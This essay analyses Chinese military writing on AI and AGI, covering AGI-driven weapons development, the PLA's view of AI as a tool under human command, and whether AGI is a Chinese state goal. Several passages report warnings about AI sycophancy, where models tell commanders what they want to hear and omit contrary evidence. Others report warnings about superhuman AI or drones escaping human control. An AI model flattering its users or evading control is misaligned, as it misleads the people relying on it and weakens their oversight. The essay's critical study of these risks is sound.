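Sun asks for cheaper equipment, because each new generation of weapons costs far more than the last. Sun wants China to hold the cost down by sharing research and using its manufacturing capacity. Alongside its major weapons, Sun wants China to build "small, smart and cheap" (小智廉) equipment, such as drones and underwater vehicles, which factories can mass-produce and replace quickly. Sun also wants early research into weapons that defeat an enemy's AI, but doesn't assign any of these tasks to a named organisation or to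 AGI.

Sun also does not distinguish clearly between using AI to design weapons and building AI into them. Sun begins one passage by saying that AI can play an important part in the research and development of combat robots, which seems to mean that AI would help design them, but then describes robots that can learn and act autonomously.

Sun leaves AGI out of this programme for developing weapons, but thinks that chips imitating the brain's neurons would have intelligence similar to people's if scientists worked out how the brain remembers and reasons. Sun also warns readers against treating AI as a god.

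Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai, of the Southwest Institute of Technology and Engineering in Chongqing, come closer to discussing invention in *Offensive and Defensive Operations and Future Trends of Intelligent Warfare* (2024). The paper appeared in *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), a journal of the National University of Defense Technology. They consider AI's "innovative power" (创新力) and want China to build intelligent combat forces and systems for attack and defence faster. Their aims include improving the ability to design combat systems, build up equipment and innovate in technology.

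Tong and Huang's abstract discusses AI with "innovative power" alongside the regularities of attack and defence and the "balance point" of intelligent war. This suggests a general essay on strategy, though the phrase could also refer to an AI that invents weapons. The abstract and keywords mention neither AGI nor superhuman AI, and the call for faster work does not name an organisation to carry it out. Because the call is for more innovation in military AI, it would be wrong to quote it as support for building AGI.

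Researchers at the National Defense University link AI most directly to faster weapons development, but only a secondary report of their work is available. According to Defense One, they regard large language models as pivotal to military operations because the models can process large amounts of data, write code and accelerate weapons development. Defense One does not name the researchers or the publication, so it is unclear how much they wrote on the point or what they asked the PLA to do.

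Their claim is plausible even without AGI. A modern weapon contains a great deal of software, for navigation, radio links and displays, and programmers spend much of their time writing and testing it. A general-purpose model that helps them would shorten this work, much as it does for programmers at a bank.

Wu Mingxi would be a natural person to make the larger case. A colleague's endorsement on a bookseller's page for Wu's book *Intelligent Wars* credits Wu with decades of research on defence technology, armament and equipment. The book appeared in Chinese in 2020, and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control invited Wu to give eight talks on it that summer. But general AI is at most a side issue in the book. No chapter title in the English edition, *Intelligent Warfare*, mentions it, and the publisher's description has the two sides fighting through virtual and unmanned systems, which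 is again AI used in weapons rather than to develop them.

Open enthusiasm for AGI and superhuman AI is easier to find among China's civilian scientists. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) quoted eleven Chinese experts who favour general AI or research leading towards it. They worked at universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a civilian institute in Beijing. None of the quotations mentions weapons. In the boldest, Huang Tiejun of Peking University called superhuman AI an "evolutionary trend" and said that human limitations should not restrict technological innovation.

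Even this enthusiasm is not always for AGI. Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and took 通用人工智能 in them to mean more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level.

### The argument at full strength

None of these authors sets out the whole case for AGI in weapons development, but an advocate could build it from their premises. Sun says that weapons are becoming too expensive and that every major army faces this problem. Part of the expense is the labour of specialists who take many years to train, so a country cannot quickly double their number.

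AGI would remove the limit on how many ideas a weapons design office can pursue. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, describes machines that could do anything a person can now do with a laptop and an internet connection. Most engineering work before the first prototype can be done that way. An office that can pursue two ideas today could pursue fifty by running more copies of the program, and could drop the bad ideas early.

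The advantage might also grow with time. Rong and Hu stress that AGI improves in short cycles and keeps evolving. China's national AI plan of 2017 sets the goal of a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), which Hannas and colleagues think implies an ever-widening gap between the leader and the rest, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. If so, a country that automated weapons research first could also be the first to improve the automation, and a rival that started two years later might never catch up.

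With superhuman AI, the argument also covers designs that people would not find. A weapons developer could apply Huang's principle, though Huang was not discussing weapons. If engineers cannot understand the best design, an army that insists on understanding its equipment will have worse equipment.

Another argument is competition with rival militaries. Liu Xiaoguang, a PLA colonel writing in English, argues that competition over military AI among the great powers will inevitably push other armed forces to take preventive measures. Rong and Hu want the PLA to study AGI deeply so that it does not fall behind. Advocates can justify studying AGI even if it is distant and has only a modest chance of being built, because a few researchers cost little and being years late could do great harm.

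This last point is the hardest to answer, but it justifies only following the research and trying out the tools. A large programme to build AGI for weapons work would require evidence that AGI is achievable and that a shortage of thinking is what limits weapons development.

### A drone's wing, from requirements to production

Developing a wing for a small unarmed drone that photographs farmland is a harmless example that helps show how much of weapons development is thinking. The work involves, in turn, requirements, candidate designs, simulation, testing and production. At each step, today's AI could do some of the work, while other parts would need AGI or something other than intelligence.

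The requirements list what the drone has to do: carry a camera of a certain weight, stay up for three hours, land on grass and cost no more than the farmer will pay. A language model can already turn a conversation with the farmer into such a list and detect that a tiny battery can't keep the drone up for three hours. Like a good engineer, AGI could then spend a week on the farm and discover that the farmer really needs two short flights a day.

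Military requirements are harder to set because they depend on guesses about an enemy many years from now. AGI might guess better. But the choice between a few long-range drones and many short-range ones also depends on what the buyer values and which risks the buyer will accept, and a cleverer engineer can't decide that for the buyer.

The next step is to propose shapes. A long, narrow wing has less drag than a short, wide one, so it needs less power, but it bends more. Engineers have long used software that varies the length, width and thickness within a template and keeps the best results. Machine learning lets them try many more shapes. An AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out with other software, can write the code for the search, run it and report the results.

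The search usually keeps the template fixed, so it doesn't consider whether the drone should have two wings or whether a cheap balloon would do the job. Today's models can suggest such alternatives when asked, but it is hard to know which ones deserve six months of work. Engineers decide that using judgement built up over many projects. An AI that had this judgement across aerodynamics, materials and costs, and acted on it without being asked, would be doing much of what people mean by AGI.

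Engineers then simulate how air will flow over each candidate. A full calculation can take hours, so they train a neural network on earlier calculations to estimate the answer in seconds. The network is reliable for wings like those in its training data but much less so for unusual ones. Agents can set up the simulations and fix many of the faults that stop them. AGI would be more useful when a simulation runs without faults but gives a wrong result, because someone then has to suspect that the model has left something out, such as the way the wing's thin skin ripples in the wind.

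The team builds a wing and tests it in a wind tunnel, then on a drone. AI already helps interpret the measurements. Chen's hypersonics team wanted that help because experiments at higher speeds produce much more data. AI can also choose the next test so that the team learns the most from it. If the wing shakes at one speed and no one knows why, AGI could propose causes and devise a test to distinguish between them. To build and fly the next wing, the Modern War Institute's machine with a laptop would still have to ask a technician or control a robot that could do a technician's work.

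Production requires moulds, materials, suppliers and a way to catch faulty parts. Cameras with AI software can find cracks and bubbles, and other software can plan deliveries. AGI could redesign the wing so that an ordinary factory could make it in half the time. Production is the step that matters most for Sun's small, smart and cheap equipment, but it also depends most on things that AI does not supply, such as machine tools and metal. China has many factories and engineers, and the UDLAP summary suggests that AI could amplify those advantages by lowering engineering costs and speeding up prototypes.

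Much of the gain from using AI as the researcher would come from returning to earlier steps more quickly. When a wind tunnel test reveals a problem, the team has to revise the shapes, and sometimes the requirements, which involves days of meetings. One system that understood every step could repeat this cycle many times a day, at least until it needed new hardware. ChatBearing already runs this kind of cycle for one component. The difference between helping engineers and replacing them is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it shrinks as agents do longer stretches of the work without human involvement.

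### Test data, trials and certification

Machine learning is hard to apply to weapons because there are few examples to learn from. ChatBearing has thousands of records, since bearings are standard parts that civilian machines use too. A new kind of weapon has no records, and the results of trials on older ones are secret and may be spread across several organisations.

Advocates of AGI can reasonably reply that human engineers also design new things from few examples, by reasoning from physics, and that a machine that matched them could do the same. Some Chinese research aims to build such a machine. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, favours what Hannas and colleagues describe as a "small data, big task" approach. But the reply doesn't apply to today's systems, and it assumes that a machine could match human engineers in this way, which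 is the point in dispute.

Secrecy is a separate difficulty, and the central one in the UDLAP summary. China's defence networks have no physical connection to the public internet, so developers cannot use most current language models for sensitive weapons work. Many defence engineering experiments are therefore exploratory and limited to non-sensitive research. To go further, China would have to build a separate, classified AI infrastructure. The obstacles to this are mainly money and organisation, because a developer can copy a model onto an isolated network and run it there. AGI would face the same barrier, and using it would also raise the worry of giving a very capable system access to all the country's weapons secrets.

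A deeper problem is the gap between simulation and trials, which better search can make worse. Suppose the software compares 10,000 wings whose true drag differs by no more than 1 percent, while its estimates may be wrong by up to 5 percent either way. The wing with the lowest estimated drag will almost certainly be one whose drag the software has underestimated by nearly 5 percent. The team will pick that wing, then find in the wind tunnel that its drag is higher than estimated. The more designs an AI tries, the more likely it is to find ones that score well because of errors in the simulation.

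The usual remedy is to build several of the leading candidates, measure them and correct the simulation before searching again. An AI researcher could do this well and might need fewer rounds than people do, but it would still need the measurements. AI's success in mathematical research, where a computer can check a proof line by line, is therefore an uncertain guide to how well it would develop weapons, since the only comparable check on a wing is to fly it.

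Certification adds time that has little to do with intelligence. Before a customer accepts the drone, the maker has to show that its wing will survive years of use, including heat, cold and rough landings. If that means bending the wing a million times at one bend a second, the test takes nearly twelve days, whoever designed the wing. Weapons must also be shown to be safe to store and handle, and some of that requires waiting to see how materials age.

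These delays would limit how much time AGI could save. Suppose the wing takes 24 months, ten of them at desks and fourteen in workshops and on test sites. If AI makes the desk work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over fourteen months, only 1.7 times as fast. If better planning also halves the physical work, the total falls to about seven months, more than three times as fast. AGI's value to a weapons developer would depend heavily on how many tests it could make unnecessary.

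A government can also speed up the physical part directly by building more wind tunnels, test sites and factories. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) reports a study in which researchers at China's top defence university link faster weapons development to the nationwide mobilisation of resources that also produced the BeiDou satellites and the Tiangong space station. Sun looks to the same national system to reduce the cost of equipment. An advocate of AGI could welcome the extra test sites, since they would remove the delays that AI leaves. But national mobilisation also gives China a way to speed up its weapons programmes without AGI, and China already knows how to use it.

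Testing would matter even more with superhuman AI, because engineers might not understand its designs. Engineers who understand a wing can argue from theory that it is safe in conditions they have not tried. Without that understanding, they have to rely on trials alone and need more of them, which would take up some of the time the AI saved. The army could skip the extra trials and accept the risk, which is what Rong and Hu fear when they write about immature AGI weapons on the battlefield.

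Many Chinese writers reject the idea of AI as the researcher for other reasons. In CNA's survey, they maintained that intelligent weapons, however advanced, would still need people for innovation, design, production and management. The claim about design looks weaker now that software can select a gearbox's bearings in three minutes. But CNA traces the view to Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war, and writers who hold it for that reason are unlikely to give it up because software improves.

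## The more common PLA view of AI as a tool under human command

The belief that weapons will always need human designers is part of a widely held view among PLA authors that AI will remain a tool. They think the PLA should build AI into its existing forces, where software can find targets, sort reports and propose plans, but commanders should make the decisions. These authors are nonetheless often very enthusiastic about AI.

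*PLA Daily* published a short statement of this view on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Rong and Hu's article on AGI. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the writer preferred an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes". Commanders would devise the strategy, and machines would analyse data, suggest actions and help carry out the strategy. The writer thought AI could not replace commanders because it lacks self-awareness, works within limits preset by its algorithms and seldom responds in an original way.

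The slogan leaves more decisions to machines than it seems to. If a commander orders a group of drones to stop every hostile boat entering a bay, a human has planned and AI executes, but the software decides which boats are hostile. The article also reserves "final decisions" for commanders, but how much control this gives them depends largely on which decisions count as final.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 for Chinese phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". The number of articles that gave commanders the final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share that gave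 commanders the final authority rose slightly, from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. Some of the 153 articles may have included the phrases as a formality, and the search may have missed articles that made the same point in other words.

### Why commanders should decide

*PLA Daily* most consistently cites accountability as the reason to keep AI under human command. The newspaper usually argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, however capable the algorithm. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College concludes, according to a RAND survey by Wang and colleagues, that because models cannot be held accountable for what they do, their users have to ask the right questions, know the models' limits and settle in advance who is responsible for what.

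This argument does not depend on how good AI is, so better AI will not refute it. But it shows only that a person must answer for the result, not that a person must make every decision, as its advocates claim. The captain of a ship is responsible for what its automatic defences do, even when they react faster than the captain can.

Another reason is that neural networks usually don't give reasons for their answers that a person can follow, so an officer can't easily tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. Several of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's survey called this the "black-box problem", and one paper singled out nuclear command and early warning as areas where it would be dangerous.

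The PLA also lacks data. The writers Bresnick reviewed pointed out that China has not fought a war in more than four decades and that its exercises are milder than combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy added that some military data existed only on paper. Even a real battle would produce poor training data, because the enemy tries to deceive and nobody can be sure afterwards what produced each radar trace. Wang and colleagues also found complaints about a lack of data in articles from 2024 and 2025, especially for underwater operations and air combat. PLA researchers propose filling the gap with simulated data and models that learn from few examples.

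The weakness of the PLA's own officers complicates the case for human command. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. Many officers also do not understand AI well enough to use it. PLA authors recommend standard courses and libraries of worked examples. One group suggests sending personnel to large civilian construction projects to practise working with machines.

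But an officer who can't judge a situation also can't check a machine's judgement of it. Bresnick and two colleagues argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders distrust the chain of command and may want AI to make up for a weak officer corps. Lim found almost no support for this idea in *PLA Daily*, the military's own newspaper, which has argued against it for years.

Authors cite party control of the armed forces least often as a reason for keeping AI under human command. Lim counted more than 20 articles that defended human command in operational terms, such as commanders and battlefields, for every one that did so in terms of party leadership. Lim warns against concluding that politics matters little, because the PLA does not separate professional duty from loyalty to the party. Human command supports party control because the party controls the army by appointing,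 promoting and punishing people, which it cannot do with software.

Yet a leader who doubts his generals' loyalty might trust software more. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only Xi and one other member remained on the commission. Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal articles about making military AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may simply assume it will be.

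Lim thinks the purges also make the data less reliable. A frightened officer may report that a unit is readier than it is, and a planning system that uses such reports will produce results that look precise but are wrong. This problem affects software that works from radar or camera images much less. *PLA Daily* discusses bad data at length, but Lim found no article that connected it with officers' fear of the purges. The lack of such articles is little evidence of what officers think, since nobody could publish that argument in the CMC's newspaper.

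### Three surveys of PLA writing on AI

Three surveys in English between them cover the years from 2020 to mid-2025. None set out to study AGI.

| Survey | Material | AI in weapons development | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles on obstacles to military AI, out of 130 read, 2020–2022 | Problems in building and testing weapons that contain AI | No finding; authors call current AI "weak" |
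| Takagi | All of the roughly 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory from 2023 | Some articles expect language models to write control code for robots and make research more efficient | Not by name, but some articles foresee AI that upgrades itself |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals and PLA media, January 2024 to July 2025 | Missile guidance, trajectory planning and the sharing of test data | No finding |

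The two older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Almost all of Bresnick's articles appeared before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. They present AI as suited only to specific tasks with clear boundaries, and unable to handle abstract concepts or reason beyond calculation. That was a fair description of most military software at the time, but it does not fit current language models.

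Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so the sample cannot show what share of Chinese experts are worried. Bresnick also treated recommendations as admissions of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA could damage an author's career. An author who asks for better sensors probably thinks the current ones are poor, but every army makes such requests.

These authors' writing on how to develop weapons that contain AI was about testing. They argued that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that the PLA had few standards for deciding when such a weapon was good enough. Several wanted a drone tested alone and then in a swarm. Bresnick reports nothing from them about using AI to develop weapons.

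Takagi's survey covered the newspaper during ChatGPT's first year. Forty articles dealt with AI in command decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and 10 with battlefield awareness. Weapons development was a minor subject. The articles that discussed it predicted that language models would make production more accurate and save labour, treating AI as an engineer's assistant.

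Some writers in 2023 already thought AI would outgrow its role as a tool. They expected it first to improve commanders' decisions, then to draft whole operational plans, and finally to dominate decisions from planning through to combat. Others foresaw AI that upgrades itself at high speed and fights in ways that existing theory can't explain. An opposing argument was that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it "until the technological singularity arrives", meaning the point at which machines overtake people and progress becomes unpredictable. Takagi groups articles by theme, so it is often unclear whether an idea came from one author or many.

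### The focus on kill chains

The RAND survey is the most recent, and it is mostly about kill chains. *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen them, and engineers were working on every link. Their papers cover detecting radar jamming, recognizing aircraft by their flight patterns, tracking ships and guiding missiles in the last stage of flight. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University studied how to predict an enemy drone's purpose, so that defenders do not waste missiles on a decoy.

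Two authors from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, the regional headquarters opposite Taiwan, propose changing how the PLA assigns targets. Today a commander normally decides in advance which unit will strike which target. Under their proposal, headquarters would publish a running list of targets and software would match each one to the best available weapon, as a taxi app matches passengers to drivers. The system would then complete the kill chain "autonomously". Most people would still call this system a tool, although humans would have only a small role in it.

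Wang and colleagues doubt that such plans are close to working. They found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage warehouses, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions. They say existing systems are well suited to finding and classifying targets, but tactical decisions often require an understanding of physics, causes and risks that these systems lack. Full automation of the kill chain would therefore need what they call a step change in the quality of AI. This gives PLA advocates of automating the kill chain a reason to care about AGI, though Wang and colleagues do not report any of them saying so.

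The survey does not mention AGI, but the methods described in its appendix make this weak evidence. The researchers built their list of journals as they went, and added everything published by the faculty of the College of Intelligence Science at the National University of Defense Technology. All 16 journals are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Computer Engineering and Science*. The list does not include *China Military Science*, where senior officers write about strategy. Many journals did not offer full texts online, so the researchers sometimes had only an abstract, and engineers seldom speculate about the distant future in abstracts.

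The researchers also searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword. They work at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence and were interested in AGI, but their questions were about kill chains and logistics. Their results support the claim that PLA engineers spend their time on narrower problems, but do not show how many PLA strategists think about AGI. Wang and colleagues add that they could not judge which articles mattered most, because the articles were too new for other researchers to have cited them.

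### Uncontrolled AI and escalation

Wang and colleagues were struck by how little attention PLA publications paid to AI that acts outside human control, or to the danger that AI could make a conflict escalate. They suggest that PLA researchers may not see the risks, may discuss them only in secret journals, or may leave them to civilian safety specialists.

The earlier surveys had found the opposite. Many of Takagi's articles warned that unmanned weapons might escape control, or that operations might move too fast for political leaders and turn a crisis into a war. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that AI and other new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to manage.

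A difference in sampling is a more likely explanation than PLA authors having stopped worrying between 2023 and 2024. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", or AI with "weapon". Most of those terms find authors who write about escalation. Wang and colleagues read mostly engineering journals, where papers on topics such as ship tracking have no reason to discuss nuclear war.

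*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) cites many other Chinese analyses of how AI could lead to nuclear use. They describe AI that locates an opponent's nuclear weapons, shortens the time for decisions or feeds leaders mistaken assessments. Some of this work appeared in civilian journals, but Yuan also cites the PLA's *National Defense Technology* and a *PLA Daily* article of July 2021 that calls AI a key variable in strategic stability. Chinese authors often see the United States as the source of the danger, fearing that it could use AI to find and destroy China's launchers. Even the RAND survey includes a similar warning from Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, who wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" readier to use force abroad.

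Rong and Hu's article, published in the middle of the RAND survey's period, warns of both first strikes and superhuman AI that people cannot control. One article does not refute a finding of "little attention", but it makes two of the explanations less convincing, because Rong and Hu saw the risks and the CMC's newspaper let them say so publicly.

RAND's finding is therefore better supported for uncontrolled AI than for escalation. Yuan's sources warn that AI could cause people to misjudge each other in a crisis, and Takagi's warn mostly about drones that malfunction or disobey their operators. Neither concern is about a system that outwits the people in charge of it. Few of the PLA authors these surveys cover join Rong and Hu in discussing that risk.

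### The Iran war and flattering machines

In April 2026 *PLA Daily* published a commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the commentator considered it the first war in which AI was used throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis and target identification to planning and assessment. The commentator also wrote that AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point" and that the PLA had to adopt the technology faster.

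This is a change of pace more than of principle. The commentator wanted the PLA to concentrate on tracking targets, giving early warning and predicting what the enemy will do, all of which the December 2024 article would also assign to a machine. The war did give PLA writers their first example of AI used throughout a real campaign. But the AI was existing technology used by human planners, so the example supports the case for faster adoption and adds little to the case for expecting AGI.

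Two months later the newspaper warned that the tools themselves could be dangerous because of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. According to Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the writer called it a "severe threat" and blamed the way developers train models on human feedback. A model rewarded for pleasing answers may endorse an obvious error.

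Human authority protects against a machine's mistakes only if the human can notice them. Suppose a commander believes that the enemy will advance along the coast and asks a model to assess the idea. A sycophantic model will find evidence of a coastal advance and leave out the signs of movement inland. The commander still makes the final decision, as the PLA's rule requires, but the decision is worse than it would have been without AI.

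AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian report on the article, lists the remedies that the newspaper proposed. Before the PLA uses a model, it should test whether the model sticks to the facts under pressure. A model that advises commanders should have to present its main assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion and the alternatives. Several models should check one another, and wargames against a live opponent should become routine. These measures would make the commander's role more than a formality, but they would also take time, and the kill-chain articles are about saving time.

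A better sign that this view is shifting came in August. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported on an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Taken literally, that goes beyond "humans plan and AI executes", because AI would also do part of the planning. But "decisions" could mean anything from choosing a radio frequency to ordering an attack. In the same issue, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended the usual arrangement, in which algorithms help commanders handle information and draw up plans.

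*PLA Daily* has since printed articles that differ in emphasis. One in October 2026 opened with Friedrich Engels's observation that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against the will of their commanders. Another, in December 2026, insisted that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war. The newspaper now calls for AI more urgently, but it still holds that humans must make those decisions.

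### Where the tool view and the case for AGI part

The two camps disagree less than one might expect about whether AI will change war. Zhang (2024), in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Chinese navy's newspaper, rejects both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do anything. Zhang thinks that AI can transform the form of war but not its essence of politics and bloodshed, and that soldiers and ordinary people will still decide who wins. Yet Zhang also expects new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", which is as strong a claim as most advocates of AGI would make.

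Authors who see AI as a tool expect the change to come from connecting existing weapons and using them faster. Rong and Hu expect more from faster science, so they think the largest effects would come from weapons that do not exist yet. On the first view, an army needs data links, training courses and better records; on the second, it should care at least as much about its laboratories. So far the evidence favours the first view, since the Iran campaign and the PLA's own warehouses offer examples of it, and nobody can yet point to a weapon that AGI invented.

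The tool view differs more sharply from Rong and Hu's article on timing. A brigade commander has to be ready for a war that could start next year, with software the brigade can get. Rong and Hu's article gives no date for AGI, and a planner can't order equipment for an event with no date. Many writers who hold the tool view are discussing only the next few years and would have no reason to object if someone else studied later ones, so the view is not a forecast that AGI will never arrive.

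Rong and Hu mostly agree with the majority about the authority of machines, because they too want people to stay in control. But many of the majority's reasons for human control would no longer hold with AGI. The December 2026 article credits algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and the processing of large amounts of information, and people with understanding complex situations, grasping the nature of war, judging values and bearing final responsibility. A machine that matched people across most intellectual tasks would also understand complex situations, and probably much about war. It would also not be limited to unoriginal responses, as the December 2024 writer thought AI was.

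The need for someone to be responsible would remain a reason for human command, as would the party's wish to command through people it can punish. These reasons are strong enough to keep a person issuing the orders, but probably not to keep that person making the decisions if the machine's advice were usually better and an enemy were acting on similar advice within seconds. According to Lim, *PLA Daily* already describes commanders who give machines limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene. That autonomy could grow year by year without anyone renouncing the principle of human command.

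None of this would stop the PLA from using AGI to develop weapons. The rule about final decisions covers orders in war, which an AI designing a radar would not give. A PLA engineer could fully agree with the December 2024 article and still want to use AGI to design weapons, with a person approving each design. That safeguard has the same weakness as the commander's, because approval offers little protection if the engineer can no longer tell a good design from a bad one.

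## Two readings of the writings as evidence of China's intentions

Chinese companies and civilian institutes are more likely than the armed forces to build the AGI that a PLA engineer could use to design a radar. Foreign analysts who ask whether China is trying to build AGI have therefore argued mostly about civilian policy documents. Some conclude that the party leadership has made AGI a state goal, which would mean Rong and Hu were writing about something their government already wants. Others conclude that the leadership wants today's kind of AI in every factory and hospital and is not racing to build AGI, so the two were thinking well ahead of their government if this reading is right.

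### The case that AGI is a goal of the state

Matthew Johnson made this case in October 2025 in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. He follows AGI through eight years of Chinese documents and argues that it began as an unstated aim and later became explicit.

The series starts with the national AI plan of July 2017. In it, the State Council, China's cabinet, included among its research aims "data-driven" mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. It also wanted AI with a strong ability to generalize. In October 2018 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leaders, and urged scientists to venture into the field's "uncharted zones". Xi did not use the term 通用人工智能, but Johnson thinks the speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, since Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic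 theory and for Chinese control of the key technologies.

In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu Songchun's researchers work on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human. In May 2023 the city published measures to promote 通用人工智能. The measures covered shared computing power, open training data, research on large models, and "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robots and brain-inspired systems. That December a competition in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies. One in Anhui province drew more than 300 project teams, and winners who set up there could receive provincial subsidies. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme with five branches, including brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which acts in the world through a robot or other machine.

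Xi led another Politburo session on AI that same month, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many people considered close to the best American ones. Johnson takes Xi's call to win the advantage in AI as a tacit endorsement of AGI. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for putting AI into science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson takes the plan as confirmation that the leadership now treats AGI as a goal.

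Johnson's best argument, which does not depend on any one document, is that China's leaders pursue both AGI and the spread of AI through the economy because each helps the other. Companies and hospitals that use AI supply commercial value and public support, and advanced research supplies models that China controls. Analysts often treat the two goals as alternatives, but if Johnson is right, a plan full of adoption targets is not evidence that China's leaders are indifferent to AGI.

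Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reach a similar view from scientific work instead of policy. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* links to an expert assessment of Chinese scientific papers that supports China's public claim to be working toward AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes initiatives there that expose AI to real-world problems to make it more general. This evidence is less vulnerable to mistranslation than Johnson's, because experts can judge from a paper what the researchers are trying to build. However, it doesn't show how much the leadership cares about this work.

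Johnson does not discuss PLA authors, but a supporter could add them to the series. Rong and Hu expected AGI to accelerate science, and seven months later the State Council called for large models built for scientific research. The dates fit less well with Johnson's claim that R1 made AGI look attainable to the leadership. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and *PLA Daily* printed Rong and Hu's full-page article the next morning. They almost certainly wrote it before the release, so they were not following a line that DeepSeek's success had inspired.

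### The double meaning in Johnson's documents

Johnson translates 通用人工智能 as AGI throughout. The table gives the wording of the main documents and the meaning that best fits each.

| Document | Wording | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | "Data-driven" models and theory of 通用人工智能 | Unclear |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, 2020 | Agents with core human cognitive abilities | AGI |
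| Beijing measures, May 2023 | "New paths" to 通用人工智能, and support for large models | A mixture |
| Inner Mongolia and Anhui competitions, December 2023 | Innovative applications of 通用人工智能 | General-purpose AI |
| Shanghai programme, April 2025 | Five branches of "new generation" 通用人工智能 | Unclear |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Term absent | None |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | 通用大模型, general-purpose large models | General-purpose AI |
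| AI+ plan, August 2025 | Term absent | None |

The Beijing institute is Johnson's strongest evidence, because its stated task refers to human abilities. But governments support many kinds of long-term research, and helping to found one institute does not make its subject a national priority. The competitions are evidence against Johnson's reading. Companies can't enter applications of AI that nobody has built, so the organisers must have meant existing AI.

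The same is true of the June 2025 meeting, where officials of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology discussed how to develop general and industry-specific large models together. "General" here distinguishes these models from ones built for a particular industry. The meeting shows only that the ministry wanted factories to use large models, though Johnson concludes from it that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy.

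"Generalization" in the 2017 plan is also less ambitious than it sounds. In machine learning, a system generalizes if it works on examples it was not trained on. For example, a program that reads handwritten postcodes generalizes if it can read the handwriting of people whose writing was not in its training data.

Johnson argues that Xi's words at the April 2025 session covered AGI, because Xi spoke of new-generation AI and, on Johnson's reading, the 2017 plan defined that term to include 通用人工智能. The argument is no stronger than that reading of the plan. Johnson also translates Xi's phrase 占领先机、赢得优势 as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive". 先机 is an early chance or a head start, and Johnson later translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand". Many people in Washington believe that the first country with AGI would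 gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and the translation makes Xi appear to share that belief.

The official report of the session, partly translated in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, is mostly about putting AI to use. Xi listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many uses for AI and a huge market, and asked for company-led innovation that would upgrade traditional industries.

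The session does help Johnson's case in one way. Zheng Nanning, the Xi'an Jiaotong University professor who briefed the Politburo, had a worked-out view of AGI, whether or not he presented it that day. According to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zheng expects AGI to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens, as well as process data.

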